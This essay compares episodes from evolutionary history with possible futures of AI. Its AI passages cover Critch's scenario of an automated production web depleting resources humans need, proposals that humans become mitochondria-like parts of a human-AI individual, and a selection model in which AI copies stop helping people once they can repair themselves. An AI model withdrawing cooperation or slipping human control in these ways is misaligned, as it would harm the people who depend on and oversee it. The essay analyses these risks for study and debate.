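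Anaerobes were also not the main victims. In the team's explanation, the oxygen producers had used up the nutrients in the sea and become scarcer, so oxygen fell as well. This is better evidence that a newcomer can harm itself by depleting its resources than that it exterminated the incumbents.

### Where the anaerobes live now

Anaerobes still flourish in seabed mud, waterlogged soil, deep rock and animal guts. These refuges persist partly because of organisms that use oxygen. In seabed mud, for example, microbes near the surface use up the oxygen before it reaches the layers below.

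The anaerobes' retreat was also very slow. Most of the deep ocean remained poor in oxygen long after the atmosphere changed, and Lyons and colleagues find that it became oxygenated and stayed that way only from about 360 million years ago. Anaerobes therefore kept much of the largest habitat on Earth for another two billion years.

Some anaerobes probably evolved because of the change. *Phylogenomic Evidence for the Origin of Obligate Anaerobic Anammox Bacteria* estimates that anammox bacteria, which oxygen inhibits, arose about 2.1 billion years ago. They get energy by combining ammonium with nitrite, and other microbes produce much of that nitrite by using oxygen to break down ammonium. Lyons and colleagues report one estimate that anammox bacteria now produce 30–50% of the nitrogen gas that comes from the oceans. The new atmosphere also increased the supply of sulphate and nitrate, which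 many anaerobes use in place of oxygen.

The anaerobes lost dominance but survived, which is one of the four outcomes for an incumbent. They lost the surface but still carry out a large share of the planet's chemistry. The University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it* reports that aerobes, the organisms that can live in oxygen, diversified faster after the event. Every large animal and plant descends from lineages that adapted to oxygen.

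Microbes were unusually well placed to survive in this way because they can live in a millimetre of mud, evolve quickly and acquire genes from other species. An incumbent that needs a lot of space, breeds slowly and cannot acquire genes from other species would have had a harder time in the same refuges.

### Land plants and the Late Devonian

The Late Devonian extinctions, which the critics of the second species argument cite, left a much better fossil record because the victims had shells and skeletons. The losses came in several pulses, the two largest about 372 and 359 million years ago. Reef-building corals and sponges suffered especially in the earlier of these two, and the armoured fish called placoderms disappeared at the end of the later one.

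In 1998 Thomas Algeo and Stephen Scheckler set out how land plants could have caused this. As plants evolved into trees, their deeper roots broke up rock and released phosphorus, which rivers carried to the sea, where it fertilised algae. When the algae died, the bacteria that decomposed them used up the oxygen in the water, and animals on the seabed suffocated. Plants and the burial of dead algae also removed carbon dioxide from the air, which could have cooled the climate. Plants would therefore have killed off animals with which they shared neither food nor habitat.

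Good evidence supports parts of this chain. Black shales, which form when organic matter settles in water with little oxygen, were laid down widely during the period. Matthew Smart and colleagues reported in 2022 that ancient lake beds in Greenland and Scotland contain signs of phosphorus leaving the land as trees spread.

The main weakness is the timing, since forests existed by about 385 million years ago and spread over tens of millions of years, whereas the extinctions came in short bursts. A gradual cause can have sudden effects if it crosses a threshold, as oxygen did when the sinks weakened. But large volcanic eruptions in Siberia at roughly the same time would explain the suddenness more directly. Plants may have left the seas more vulnerable to such a shock.

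In 2004 Richard Bambach, Andrew Knoll and Steve Wang found that the loss of marine genera in the Late Devonian was due more to a low rate of new genera appearing than to a high rate of extinction. Even if plants caused the entire decline, they would have done some of the damage by preventing new genera from replacing lost ones. Land plants plausibly contributed to the extinctions, but the evidence does not prove that they did, or that they were the only cause.

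### Machine industry and what humans need

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, makes the closest argument about AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He imagines companies that automate their management, then their engineering, and finally nearly all their other work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with one another until they form a "production web" that no longer needs human labour. They eventually use up or destroy "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines". Critch's examples are farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

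Nobody in the story sets out to kill anyone, and it makes little difference which company automates first. Critch therefore blames competitive pressure to produce more and doubts that correcting or shutting down any single AI system would be enough.

Low niche overlap protects an incumbent from competition, but it can increase the danger from a newcomer's waste or depletion of resources. A newcomer that does not breathe or eat has no reason of its own to keep the air and soil fit for those that do. Cyanobacteria, by contrast, needed liquid water and nutrients, so a frozen or nutrient-depleted ocean harmed them too.

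The three resources are not equally vulnerable. About 209,500 of every million molecules of air are oxygen, and burning fuel currently removes about 4 of them a year. At that rate, losing a tenth of the oxygen would take around 5,000 years, or about 50 years if industry were a hundred times as large. Shortages of land and fresh water could come much sooner, since people already compete for both.

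In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) puts the chance of extinction through loss of control over an early advanced AI at about 35%, and adds another 50% for a gradual handover of the economy that kills people through pollution, resource depletion or war. These are personal estimates. Critch's reasoning is partly that 1–10% of people would tolerate the handover while it made them more powerful. Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve humans but not machines, such as healthcare and farming, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping people alive.

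One reply is that humans, unlike cyanobacteria, can foresee the effects of what they are doing and can stop. Richards and colleagues count any expansion of AI's infrastructure among their checkpoints, since "data centers do not build themselves". A commenter on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* adds that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. On this view, the harder part is getting them to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it, and AI could help with both.

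Critch's story includes reasons why regulation might still fail. Cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court. Countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow richer, so strict countries relax their rules or lose influence. By the time the damage is clear, people depend on the companies for their basic needs. Another commenter asked how humans could keep laws in their favour without the economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that humans must keep some of that power to survive, and gave them about a 15% chance of doing so.

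Experience with pollution supports both sides. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. But carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades after scientists had explained the danger. Substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals were fairly cheap and only a few companies made them, while most of the economy ran on fossil fuels. An economy that depended on automated industry would be closer to the fossil fuel case, so regulation would have the best chance before that dependence developed.

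## Mitochondria and the fate of an incumbent that merges

Rising oxygen harmed microbes that had no defence against it, but some bacteria could use it to get more energy from food. The descendants of one such bacterium live inside our cells as mitochondria. Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms are eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. They all descend from a cell that formed when this bacterium merged with another kind of microbe, an archaeon. The merger began as an endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another, and the two eventually became a single organism.

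### Two ancestries in one cell

Mitochondria have their own DNA, make some of their own proteins and multiply by dividing, as bacteria do. In the late 1960s, Lynn Margulis revived the idea that they were once bacteria. Their genes have since turned out to match those of one large group of bacteria, the alphaproteobacteria, and *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* describes this origin as "indisputable".

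The DNA in the nucleus has a more mixed ancestry. According to *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, the genes that came from archaea mostly copy DNA, read it and translate it into proteins. Genes that run the cell's chemistry more often come from bacteria. The enzyme archaea use to read DNA is as complex as ours, and 10 of its 13 parts have counterparts in eukaryotes (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira (2026), in *Asgard archaea*).

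In 2015 researchers studying DNA from deep-sea mud discovered the first Asgard archaea, now the closest known relatives of eukaryotes. Asgards have hundreds of genes that biologists had previously found only in eukaryotes. *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia suggests their close association* describes a dispute over whether eukaryotes branched off from within the archaea or beside them. Some researchers still hold the second view, which would change the host's place in the family tree but not the bacterium's part in the merger.

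The main difficulty with the idea that the host was an archaeon is that archaea build their membranes from different fats than bacteria do, and eukaryotes use the bacterial kind. Either the archaeon replaced its membrane, or it had moved into a different bacterium before the ancestor of mitochondria arrived. In the second case, the archaeon became the nucleus and that bacterium supplied the cell's outer membrane.

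### Trade, capture or parasitism

The merger may have begun with the archaeon living on hydrogen that the bacterium released as waste, as William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998. In their account, the archaeon got more hydrogen the closer it lived to the bacterium, and eventually surrounded it. Or the host may have been a predator that swallowed the bacterium and failed to digest it. The bacterium could also have been a parasite. In 2014 Zhang Wang and Martin Wu reconstructed the genes of the mitochondrial ancestor and concluded that it had taken energy from its host.

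Living Asgards fit the trading account best. The ones that biologists have grown need other microbes around them, and they have long protrusions that may help them exchange substances. They also have no internal compartments (Speijer 2026, *Eukaryogenesis*), whereas a predator would have needed some way to engulf and digest its prey. But living Asgards have had about as long to change as we have, so they may be a poor guide to what the host was like.

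The parasite account drew support from an apparent kinship between mitochondria and *Rickettsia*, the bacteria that cause typhus. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) weakens that support with a newer family tree, in which mitochondria branch off before the group that includes *Rickettsia*. The paper's dates can't settle whether the host was a predator, because the machinery for digesting prey seems to have evolved at about the same time as the merger.

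### How the bacterium lost its independence

A free-living alphaproteobacterium usually has several thousand genes. A human mitochondrion has 37, of which 13 code for proteins. The most gene-rich mitochondria known, in the single-celled organism *Reclinomonas*, have fewer than 70 protein-coding genes, and those of the malaria parasite have three. Human mitochondria use more than 1,100 kinds of protein, so about 99% of them come from genes in the nucleus.

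Some of the missing genes became unnecessary inside a host, and others moved to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks open, pieces of its DNA can end up in the nucleus, and the cell survives because it has other mitochondria. A gene that moves this way is useful to the mitochondrion only if its protein can get back. For that, the nuclear copy must gain a short extra sequence that labels the protein for delivery. Channels in the mitochondrion's membranes recognise the label and pull the protein inside. The mitochondrion can then lose its own copy of the gene without harm. Genes seldom move the other way, since a cell with a burst nucleus usually dies.

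Kay and colleagues date some of the genes for these channels to between about 2.2 and 2.0 billion years ago, which by their estimate was soon after the merger. Several of these genes came from the bacterium, so its genes helped build the system that made it dependent. Some of its other genes now work in the nucleus, where they help repair DNA. The bacterium therefore had a lasting influence on the whole cell but could no longer reproduce without it.

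### The lineage that discarded its mitochondria

For decades, every eukaryote that biologists examined closely had mitochondria or shrunken remnants of them. Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, reported the first exception, *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from a group that lives in animal guts. They found about 16,600 protein-coding genes in it, but none of the genes characteristic of mitochondria.

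Such genes can also change so much that a search misses them. As a check, Karnkowska and colleagues looked for genes for the Golgi apparatus, another compartment, which nobody had seen in this organism under a microscope. They found many, so their methods could detect a compartment that microscopy had missed.

*Monocercomonoides* gets its energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen. The one essential job left for mitochondria was making the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need, as they do in nearly all other eukaryotes. Its ancestors had picked up genes from other bacteria for making these clusters a different way. Its relatives have remnants of mitochondria, so its lineage must have had mitochondria and lost them. A follow-up, *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, found the same loss in two related species and dated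 it to about 100 million years ago.

Absorption is therefore not always permanent. The mitochondria in this lineage had been part of the cell for well over a billion years, and they disappeared after the host gained another way to perform the last function it needed them for.

### Whether mitochondria made complex cells possible

In 2010 Nick Lane and William Martin argued that complex cells could not have evolved without mitochondria. Bacteria and archaea that respire do so on their cell membrane. When a round cell doubles in width, its surface grows fourfold but its volume eightfold, so each unit of volume gets half as much energy. A cell could fold extra membrane inside itself, but in Lane and Martin's view it would also need genes close to that membrane to control it. Giant bacteria have thousands of copies of their entire genome, apparently for this reason. Mitochondria have lost all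 but a few of their genes, so a cell can have hundreds of mitochondria with little energy spent on their genes. Lane and Martin estimated that this allowed a 200,000-fold increase in the number of genes a cell could use.

Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov disputed this in 2015 and 2017. They compared the energy that cells of many sizes need to grow and maintain themselves, and found that it rose smoothly with volume, without a jump between bacteria and eukaryotes. An extra gene also takes up a smaller share of a large cell's energy use, so large cells could support more genes whether or not they had mitochondria. In 2022 Paul Schavemaker and Sergio Muñoz-Gómez concluded that early eukaryotes of modest size could have managed without mitochondria, but that larger cells would have run short of membrane.

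*Monocercomonoides* shows that a complex cell can live without mitochondria, but not that complexity can evolve without them, because its ancestors had them. The smooth curve is a stronger objection to Lane and Martin, although it comes from present-day cells, which have had two billion years to match their energy supply to their size. It seems most likely that mitochondria gave a modest advantage that mattered more as cells grew larger.

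### Dating the merger

If the host was already complex when the bacterium arrived, mitochondria can't have caused that complexity. Kay and colleagues dated gene duplications to test whether the host was complex by then. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the two copies then accumulate differences and can take on different functions. The number of differences indicates how long ago the duplication happened, once fossils of known age have helped to set the rate of change.

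Researchers dated duplications in 135 gene families, 95 from archaea and 40 from bacteria. The host's lineage separated from other known archaea about 3 billion years ago. The merger was probably under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes lived 1.8 to 1.67 billion years ago. About 85% of the duplications in archaeal genes came before the merger. The genes duplicated in that period included ones for an internal skeleton, for moving material between compartments and for some functions of a nucleus.

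Speijer thinks these dates could be badly wrong. Mitochondria that use oxygen leak reactive by-products, which damage DNA. The bacterium was adapted to these by-products but the archaeal host was not, so the host's genes may have changed very quickly after the merger. The differences would then look as if they had taken hundreds of millions of years to build up. Speijer also asks what became of the complex hosts that never took in a bacterium. If such hosts existed for so long, some might have left descendants, but no one has found any.

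The missing hosts are the weaker part of this objection. A lineage can easily disappear without trace in two billion years, especially if its relatives with mitochondria competed with it. The possible burst of mutation is harder to dismiss. The method allows rates of change to vary, but Kay and colleagues accept that the real pattern was probably more complicated than any current method can capture. Earlier studies also found that mitochondria arrived late, but they relied on the amount of change in genes as well, so they could share the error. A living archaeon with a nucleus and no sign of ever having had mitochondria would be much better evidence.

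### How rare such mergers are

Bacteria live inside many eukaryotes, including corals, plants and plankton, but very few have become organelles, the working parts of a cell. In 2024 Tyler Coale and colleagues reported a new one, the nitroplast, which converts nitrogen gas into a form that its host, a marine alga, can use. *Living together* counts it as the fourth known organelle to begin as an independent bacterium, after mitochondria and two that carry out photosynthesis.

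The nitroplast and its ancestors have evolved alongside their hosts for about 91 million years, according to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*. The nitroplast has lost the genes for photosynthesis, divides in step with the alga and imports many proteins made by the alga. But its genome, at about 1.4 million DNA letters, is more than eighty times as long as that of a human mitochondrion. The alga can also lose the nitroplast in the laboratory when researchers supply nitrogen in another form. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* accordingly describes it as an early-stage organelle.

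Four is a minimum. Mergers whose descendants all died out would leave no trace, and others may still be undiscovered, since biologists recognised the nitroplast only recently although it is widespread in the oceans. Even so, cells have swallowed or housed bacteria an immense number of times in two billion years, so any one encounter is very unlikely to lead to a merger this complete.

### Which partner was the incumbent

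Whether the incumbent did well depends on which partner we count as the incumbent. If the bacterium moved into an established archaeon, the archaeon was the incumbent and did well. It gained a source of energy, most of the surviving genes ended up in its nucleus, and its descendants include every plant and animal. If the eukaryotic cell was the newcomer, the bacterium was an incumbent that the newcomer absorbed. The bacterium has done very well in numbers, with hundreds of its descendants in many human cells, but those descendants can't live or reproduce on their own.

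Comparisons with AI can therefore support opposite conclusions. If humans are the host, AI becomes a useful part of human life while people still decide what gets copied. If humans are the organelle, they survive because they are useful, and something else decides how many of them there should be. We can't tell from the biology which position humans would occupy, but it does suggest that supplying the energy gives a partner little power if the other holds the genes and controls reproduction.

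Most bacteria and archaea never took part in a merger, and they still flourish. Archaea are common in soil, seawater and seabed mud, and methane-producing ones live in the guts of about half of all people. The merger did very little harm to bacteria or archaea as a whole, because it involved only one small lineage from each. A merger that included every human would leave no independent humans.

### Proposals for a merger of humans and AI

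In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises one version, in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI serves as the information hub. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes humans as possible subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. In both versions, humans resemble the mitochondrion more than the nucleus.

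Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions took away the parts' autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the whole, but the parts can still fare badly. A healthy body routinely kills cells it no longer needs. People who became such parts would have escaped extinction, the outcome that Swoboda and colleagues focus on, but not the permanent disempowerment that concerns Carlsmith.

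Mitochondria descend from a separate organism, whereas people make AI. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) argues that a new partner can also come from within a lineage. The clearest biological examples are cancers that spread between animals. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as the cells of one animal and now evolve as a separate parasitic lineage. In laboratory experiments with microbes, however, mutant cells that had exploited their group became the means by which the group reproduced, so a lineage that begins inside another can also become part of it.

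For humans and AI to become one individual, the combination itself would have to reproduce and pass on its traits. Long-lasting AI systems could affect which people thrive without meeting this condition. AI that copied itself and evolved could meet it by forming stable partnerships with people. So could AI that children inherited from their parents. Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that this inheritance would require only copying the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

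Natural selection on families and their inherited AI would be very slow, because a human generation takes 25 to 30 years and developers replace AI models within months. Companies could change faster. Rainey imagines a firm whose routines and knowledge are stored in an AI system. The firm could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff there. Competition would favour firms that multiplied most reliably and kept employees who did what the system required. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria, and that having created AI would not protect them.

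The warning applies only if a merger happens, and *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Society, 2026) stresses that Rainey's paper does not predict one. Such a combination would not necessarily have a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats what would give it one as a further question.

### Partnership without a merger

Most partnerships in nature stop short of a merger. In mutualism, each species benefits but remains separate, as when people keep bees and bees pollinate crops. One hopeful argument about AI is that powerful parties with conflicting goals usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. On this view, greater ability would make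 it easier for AI to destroy humanity but also easier to avoid or cooperate with people, so ability alone is no reason to expect destruction.

The argument is right that a stronger party has options other than hostility, but greater ability can still change the odds, because it can make every option easier and some much easier than others. It also changes what the weaker party has to offer. People protect bees partly because replacing them would be expensive, and an AI that could cheaply do everything people do would have less reason to cooperate. The loss of mitochondria in *Monocercomonoides* fits this concern, because it happened after the organism's ancestors had acquired a substitute. A weaker party can also be harmed when it is ignored, as species are when farming destroys their forests.

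### When it pays AI to be helpful

Lo and Zhao work out how long an incentive to cooperate could last in their model, where people choose which AI systems to restore after shared failures. A lineage is a set of copies that share software, and it can be large. OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Each cycle of training and deployment produces a new generation of copies.

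Suppose a shared failure happens in 5% of cycles and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. People restore every helpful copy and no others, and AI cannot restore itself. A lineage that never helped would disappear at the first failure, while one that always helped would survive but grow more slowly in the other 95% of cycles. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when half its copies help, so natural selection favours that mixture even if no copy cares about people or plans ahead.

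More generally, when people offer only restoration, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure, c is the fraction of resources that helping uses, and a is AI's ability to restore itself as a fraction of humans' ability to restore it. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. If the result is negative, no copies help, and if it is above 1, all of them do. The table uses the same 5% and 10% as before.

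| Accuracy of human restoration (s) | AI's self-repair relative to human repair (a) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 100% | 0.53 or more | 0% |

Being useful to humanity in general is not enough for selection to favour helping. If people restored helpful and unhelpful copies equally often, every lineage would benefit from a thriving human population, but only the helpful ones would use resources to support it. People could also reward helpful copies between failures, and if the extra reward made up for those resources, selection would favour helping all the time.

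The incentive to help humans is fragile in other ways. Helping humans and investing in self-repair are both forms of insurance, and selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. Once self-repair gives more, helpfulness drops straight to zero. The incentive can also disappear without any new technology. If humans can do only a limited amount of repair work, each AI copy's share shrinks as the copies multiply, until the repairs it receives no longer justify the resources it uses to help humans.

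The mixture of helpful and unhelpful copies also depends on copies acting independently. If all the copies in a lineage did the same thing in each cycle, selection would favour either complete helpfulness or none. With perfect human accuracy and the same 5% and 10%, it would switch to favouring none when AI's self-repair reached about 16% of what humans provide, instead of 53%. Copies of one model often behave alike, so the lower figure may be more accurate.

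Humans may also fail to check which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone enjoys the results. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who don't check gradually replace those who do, unless those who check receive enough extra benefit themselves. This is the least realistic part of the model, because it treats the willingness to check as an inherited trait that spreads through births. A government can pay for inspections out of taxes long before natural selection has any effect. But firms and countries can still leave the work to one another.

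### Why some helpfulness may not be enough

Natural selection favours the share of helpful copies that is best for AI's growth, which may be lower than the share humans need. Suppose each helpful copy benefits the human population twice as much as each unhelpful copy harms it. Once AI's influence outweighs everything else that affects the human population, that population will shrink unless at least a third of copies are helpful. The 31% in the table's third row would fall just short, even though people in that case never restore the wrong copy.

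Chance can decide the outcome too. Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which a larger human population could do more repairs, which encouraged AI to be more helpful and so let the population grow further. More failures early on helped humans by slowing AI down. In one run, AI suffered five shared failures in the first human generation, and humans flourished. In another with the same starting conditions, it suffered only one, AI spread before it had become helpful enough, and the human population declined towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 such runs, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth.

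Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which AI could not repair itself and people offered no rewards between failures. Selection favoured enough helpfulness to sustain human growth in 2.4% of them. The figure rose to 99.7% with more frequent failures, more accurate human choices, help that burdened the AI less, and a lower share needed for human survival. They chose the ranges for illustration, so neither figure is a forecast. There are no data, for instance, on how often a failure would wipe out every copy that people did not restore.

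## Whether key innovations make lineages dominant

Lane and Martin credited the rise of complex cells to a single acquisition, the mitochondrion. Biologists have similarly credited the success of many other groups to a key innovation, a new trait that opened new ways of living. Wings and flowers are often cited as examples. The second species argument has the same form, since it credits human dominance to intelligence. If key innovations regularly made lineages dominant, any newcomer with a striking new ability would threaten incumbents.

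### What an innovation is supposed to raise

An innovation can give animals or plants access to new resources, help individuals survive and breed, increase the number of species in a clade, or make the clade more abundant. Hunter (1998), in *Key innovations and the ecology of macroevolution*, notes that biologists have used several measures, and the choice matters here as it did for the nautiloids. Flamingos and anteaters feed in ways that few other animals can, but Jablonski notes that neither group has many species. A test that counts species would miss the success of humans, who are a single species.

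A lineage can also be far more abundant than its number of species suggests. Some grasses use C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and works well in hot, dry conditions. These grasses make up less than 2% of plant species but account for about 20% of the carbon land plants take from the air, according to Osborne (2008), in *Atmosphere, ecology and evolution*.

A trait can help individuals while harming their lineage. A plant that fertilises itself can breed without a partner, but Jablonski lists self-fertilisation among the traits that may raise a species' risk of extinction. He also lists large body size in mammals.

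Researchers have mostly tested for key innovations by looking for a faster rate of producing species. In 2017 Daniel Rabosky argued that this is the wrong test. If one branch of a clade moves into a new habitat while its sister branch stays in the old one, and both fill their habitats at the same speed, neither branch has a higher rate, but the clade ends up with twice as many species as it would have had without the move. In 2023 Aryeh Miller, James Stroud and Jonathan Losos recommended returning to the term's original, ecological meaning, a feature that lets a species live in a way its ancestors could not. Under that definition, a key innovation need not multiply species or displace other species.

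### Why one origin is one data point

The simplest way to test whether an innovation increases species numbers is to compare sister clades, two branches that are equally old because they come from the same split. In 1988 Charles Mitter and colleagues compared 13 clades of plant-eating insects with sister clades that ate other things. The plant-eaters had more species in 11 of the 13 pairs. If either clade in a pair were equally likely to have more species, the plant-eaters would lead in 11 or more pairs about 1% of the time, so eating plants probably goes with having more species.

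This result is strong because it rests on 13 separate comparisons. With fewer than six, it would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, even if the clade with the trait were larger in every one. A trait that evolved once provides only one comparison, and the clade with it would be larger half the time by chance.

In 2015 Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed that widely used tests for links between traits ignore this limit. All roughly 11,000 living bird species have feathers and lack teeth. Counting each species separately would make the evidence that the two traits are connected seem overwhelming, but living birds inherited both from one common ancestor, so they provide only one case of the traits occurring together. Many of the most famous innovations, including feathers, have this problem.

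### How the standard model works

Sister-clade comparisons use little of the information in a family tree. The binary-state speciation and extinction model (BiSSE), which Maddison and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses the timing of every branch. BiSSE labels each living species 1 if it has the trait and 0 otherwise. Each group has its own origination rate (λ₀ and λ₁) and extinction rate (μ₀ and μ₁), and two more rates describe how often lineages gain the trait (q₀₁) or lose it (q₁₀).

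The calculation starts from the present and works back. D₀ is the probability that a lineage without the trait at time t before the present would produce exactly the branches and traits we observe, and D₁ is the same for a lineage with it. E₀ is the probability that a lineage without the trait would leave no living descendants. Along a branch:

dD₀/dt = −(λ₀ + μ₀ + q₀₁)D₀ + q₀₁D₁ + 2λ₀E₀D₀

The first term accounts for the chance that something happened to the lineage. The second covers the case where it gained the trait, and the third covers the case where it split but one of the new branches died out. Where the tree forks, the model multiplies the two branches' probabilities together and by the origination rate. The result at the root is the likelihood of the whole tree. Researchers then test whether the tree becomes much more likely when λ₀ and λ₁ can differ.

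In *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation*, Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) tried this on whales, dividing 73 species into small and large at a length of 3.52 metres. The log-likelihood was −258.2 with equal origination rates and −255.4 with separate ones. Twice the difference is 5.6, which should arise by chance only about 2% of the time. By the usual standard, small whales produce new species faster than large ones.

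### Effects where there are none

Rabosky and Goldberg then replaced body size with invented traits that could not have affected anything. They simulated traits evolving along the branches of the real whale tree, 100 times at each of four speeds. As a control, they did the same on computer-generated trees in which every lineage had the same origination rate. They repeated the exercise on 186 sections, of 200 to 500 species each, from the family trees of birds, fishes, amphibians and reptiles. A sound test should falsely detect an effect about 5% of the time.

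| Tree | Trait | Tests that found an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, equal rates | Simulated, no effect | 5% |
| Whales | Simulated, no effect | More than 77% |
| Whales | Assigned to species at random | 100% |
| Birds, fishes, amphibians and reptiles | Simulated, no effect | 61.5% |
| Birds, fishes, amphibians and reptiles | Length of the species' Latin name | More than 69% in each group |

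LibreTexts' *Potential Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them* explains much of this. In real trees, diversification rates vary between clades for many reasons. Dolphins, for example, have diversified faster than other whales. BiSSE compares a model in which rates never vary with one in which they vary with the trait. Both are wrong, but the second usually fits better because it allows some variation. A positive result may therefore mean only that rates differ somewhere in the tree. Rabosky and Goldberg could not fully explain the results for traits that changed rapidly or that they assigned at random.

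The model works well when its assumptions hold. In simulated trees where a trait doubled the origination rate, it detected the effect at least 97% of the time. But it also detects effects for almost any trait that has no influence on the rate. By 2015, hundreds of studies had used it or related models, and Rabosky and Goldberg suspected that many of the links those studies reported were not real.

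### Better tests

In 2016 Jeremy Beaulieu and Brian O'Meara added a hidden trait to the model, so that rates could vary for reasons unrelated to the visible trait. A supposed innovation then has to explain the tree better than an unknown cause would. *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, by Boyko and Beaulieu, extended this remedy to links between pairs of traits.

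For traits that vary continuously, such as body size, *Continuous traits and speciation rates* describes a test that estimates each species' speciation rate from the lengths of the branches leading to it. The test compares the correlation between rate and trait with the correlations that appear when traits unrelated to speciation are simulated on the same tree. The unevenness of a tree like the whales' therefore can't produce an apparent effect by itself. In simulations, the test rarely gave false positives.

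Fossils help with a different weakness, the unreliable extinction rates estimated from trees of living species alone. A 2026 study, *Phylogenetic evidence that migratory behavior increases ungulate extinction rates*, concludes that migration makes hoofed mammals more likely to die out. Its analysis of living species alone gave the opposite result, with an estimated extinction rate about nine times lower in migratory lineages than in others. However, *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models*, a 2025 simulation study, found that adding fossils to BiSSE did not stop it from linking meaningless traits to diversification.

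None of these improvements can add independent origins for a trait that evolved only once. Researchers studying such a trait have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the lineage became successful soon after the trait evolved.

### Innovations that waited

Key innovations often did not make a lineage dominant until millions of years later. Grasses arose in the Cretaceous, more than 66 million years ago, but the first grasslands formed only about 25 to 20 million years ago. C4 photosynthesis first evolved in grasses around 30 million years ago, but C4 grasslands expanded between eight and four million years ago. In the central Great Plains of North America, fossils of one largely C4 group date back to the early Miocene, at least 16 million years ago, but these grasses became common there only after eight million years ago.

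Something besides the grasses' photosynthesis must have changed, and researchers have proposed falling carbon dioxide, drier seasons and more frequent fires. Cool-climate grasses that never evolved C4 photosynthesis also produced many new species during the Miocene, so grasses would probably have had some of their success without it.

Jablonski calls such a delay a macroevolutionary lag and gives three kinds of explanation. First, some lags are artefacts. A clade that doubles its species every five million years has only 16 species after 20 million years but more than 1,000 after 50 million, so it seems to take off late even though its rate never changed. Gaps in the fossil record can also make a clade seem to take off late. Second, some clades needed more than the famous trait, and diversified only after a later trait evolved. Third, some diversified only when an opportunity arose, such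 as a new climate or the loss of a competitor.

Wasps, ants and bees seem to fit the second explanation. *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera* tested several traits that could have made this order of insects so diverse, including the sting, the narrow waist and the habit of raising young inside or on other insects. The clearest increase in diversification came when some lineages went back to eating plants, rather than with any of these traits. The study cautions that its results could be wrong in either direction, because several of the traits evolved only once and the statistical tests would miss an innovation with a delayed effect. According to *A global perspective on adaptive radiation*, the first land vertebrates also diversified widely only after a second step, when some of them began to eat plants.

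Wainwright and Price (2016) conclude that an innovation's effect depends on how much it improves performance, what opportunities exist, and what the animal gives up. Many fish have a second set of jaws in the throat that processes food, and in some groups these jaws have become exceptionally powerful. This innovation helped several groups diversify, but it limits the size of the prey they can swallow. In 2015 Matthew McGee and colleagues argued that this limit contributed to the loss of fish-eating cichlids in Lake Victoria after the Nile perch arrived, because the perch could eat large prey much faster.

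### Traits that succeeded repeatedly

The best evidence that innovations matter comes from traits that evolved many times. In 1995 John Hunter and Jukka Jernvall studied the hypocone, an extra cusp on the upper molars that gives mammals a larger surface for grinding food. It had evolved more than 20 times. Mammals with the cusp were more diverse than those without it, and they included most of the plant-eaters. One clade's chance success cannot explain a pattern with so many origins, although some groups acquired the cusp without becoming diverse.

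Several of the stronger cases involve eating plants, including Mitter's insects and the hypocone. Plants are an enormous food supply that most animals cannot digest well, so a lineage that gains access to them can expand without taking food from its relatives that eat meat or insects, and is more likely to harm the plants than those relatives.

Adhesive toepads helped lizards move into trees and stay there, but lizards with pads did not become dominant or shut out those without them. Stroud and Miller used a family tree of 2,692 lizard species and found that toepads had arisen in three major clades, while life in trees had arisen more than 100 times. Most lineages that moved into trees therefore did so without pads. Lineages with pads were less likely to leave the trees, and ground-dwelling lineages that already had pads moved into trees at a high rate.

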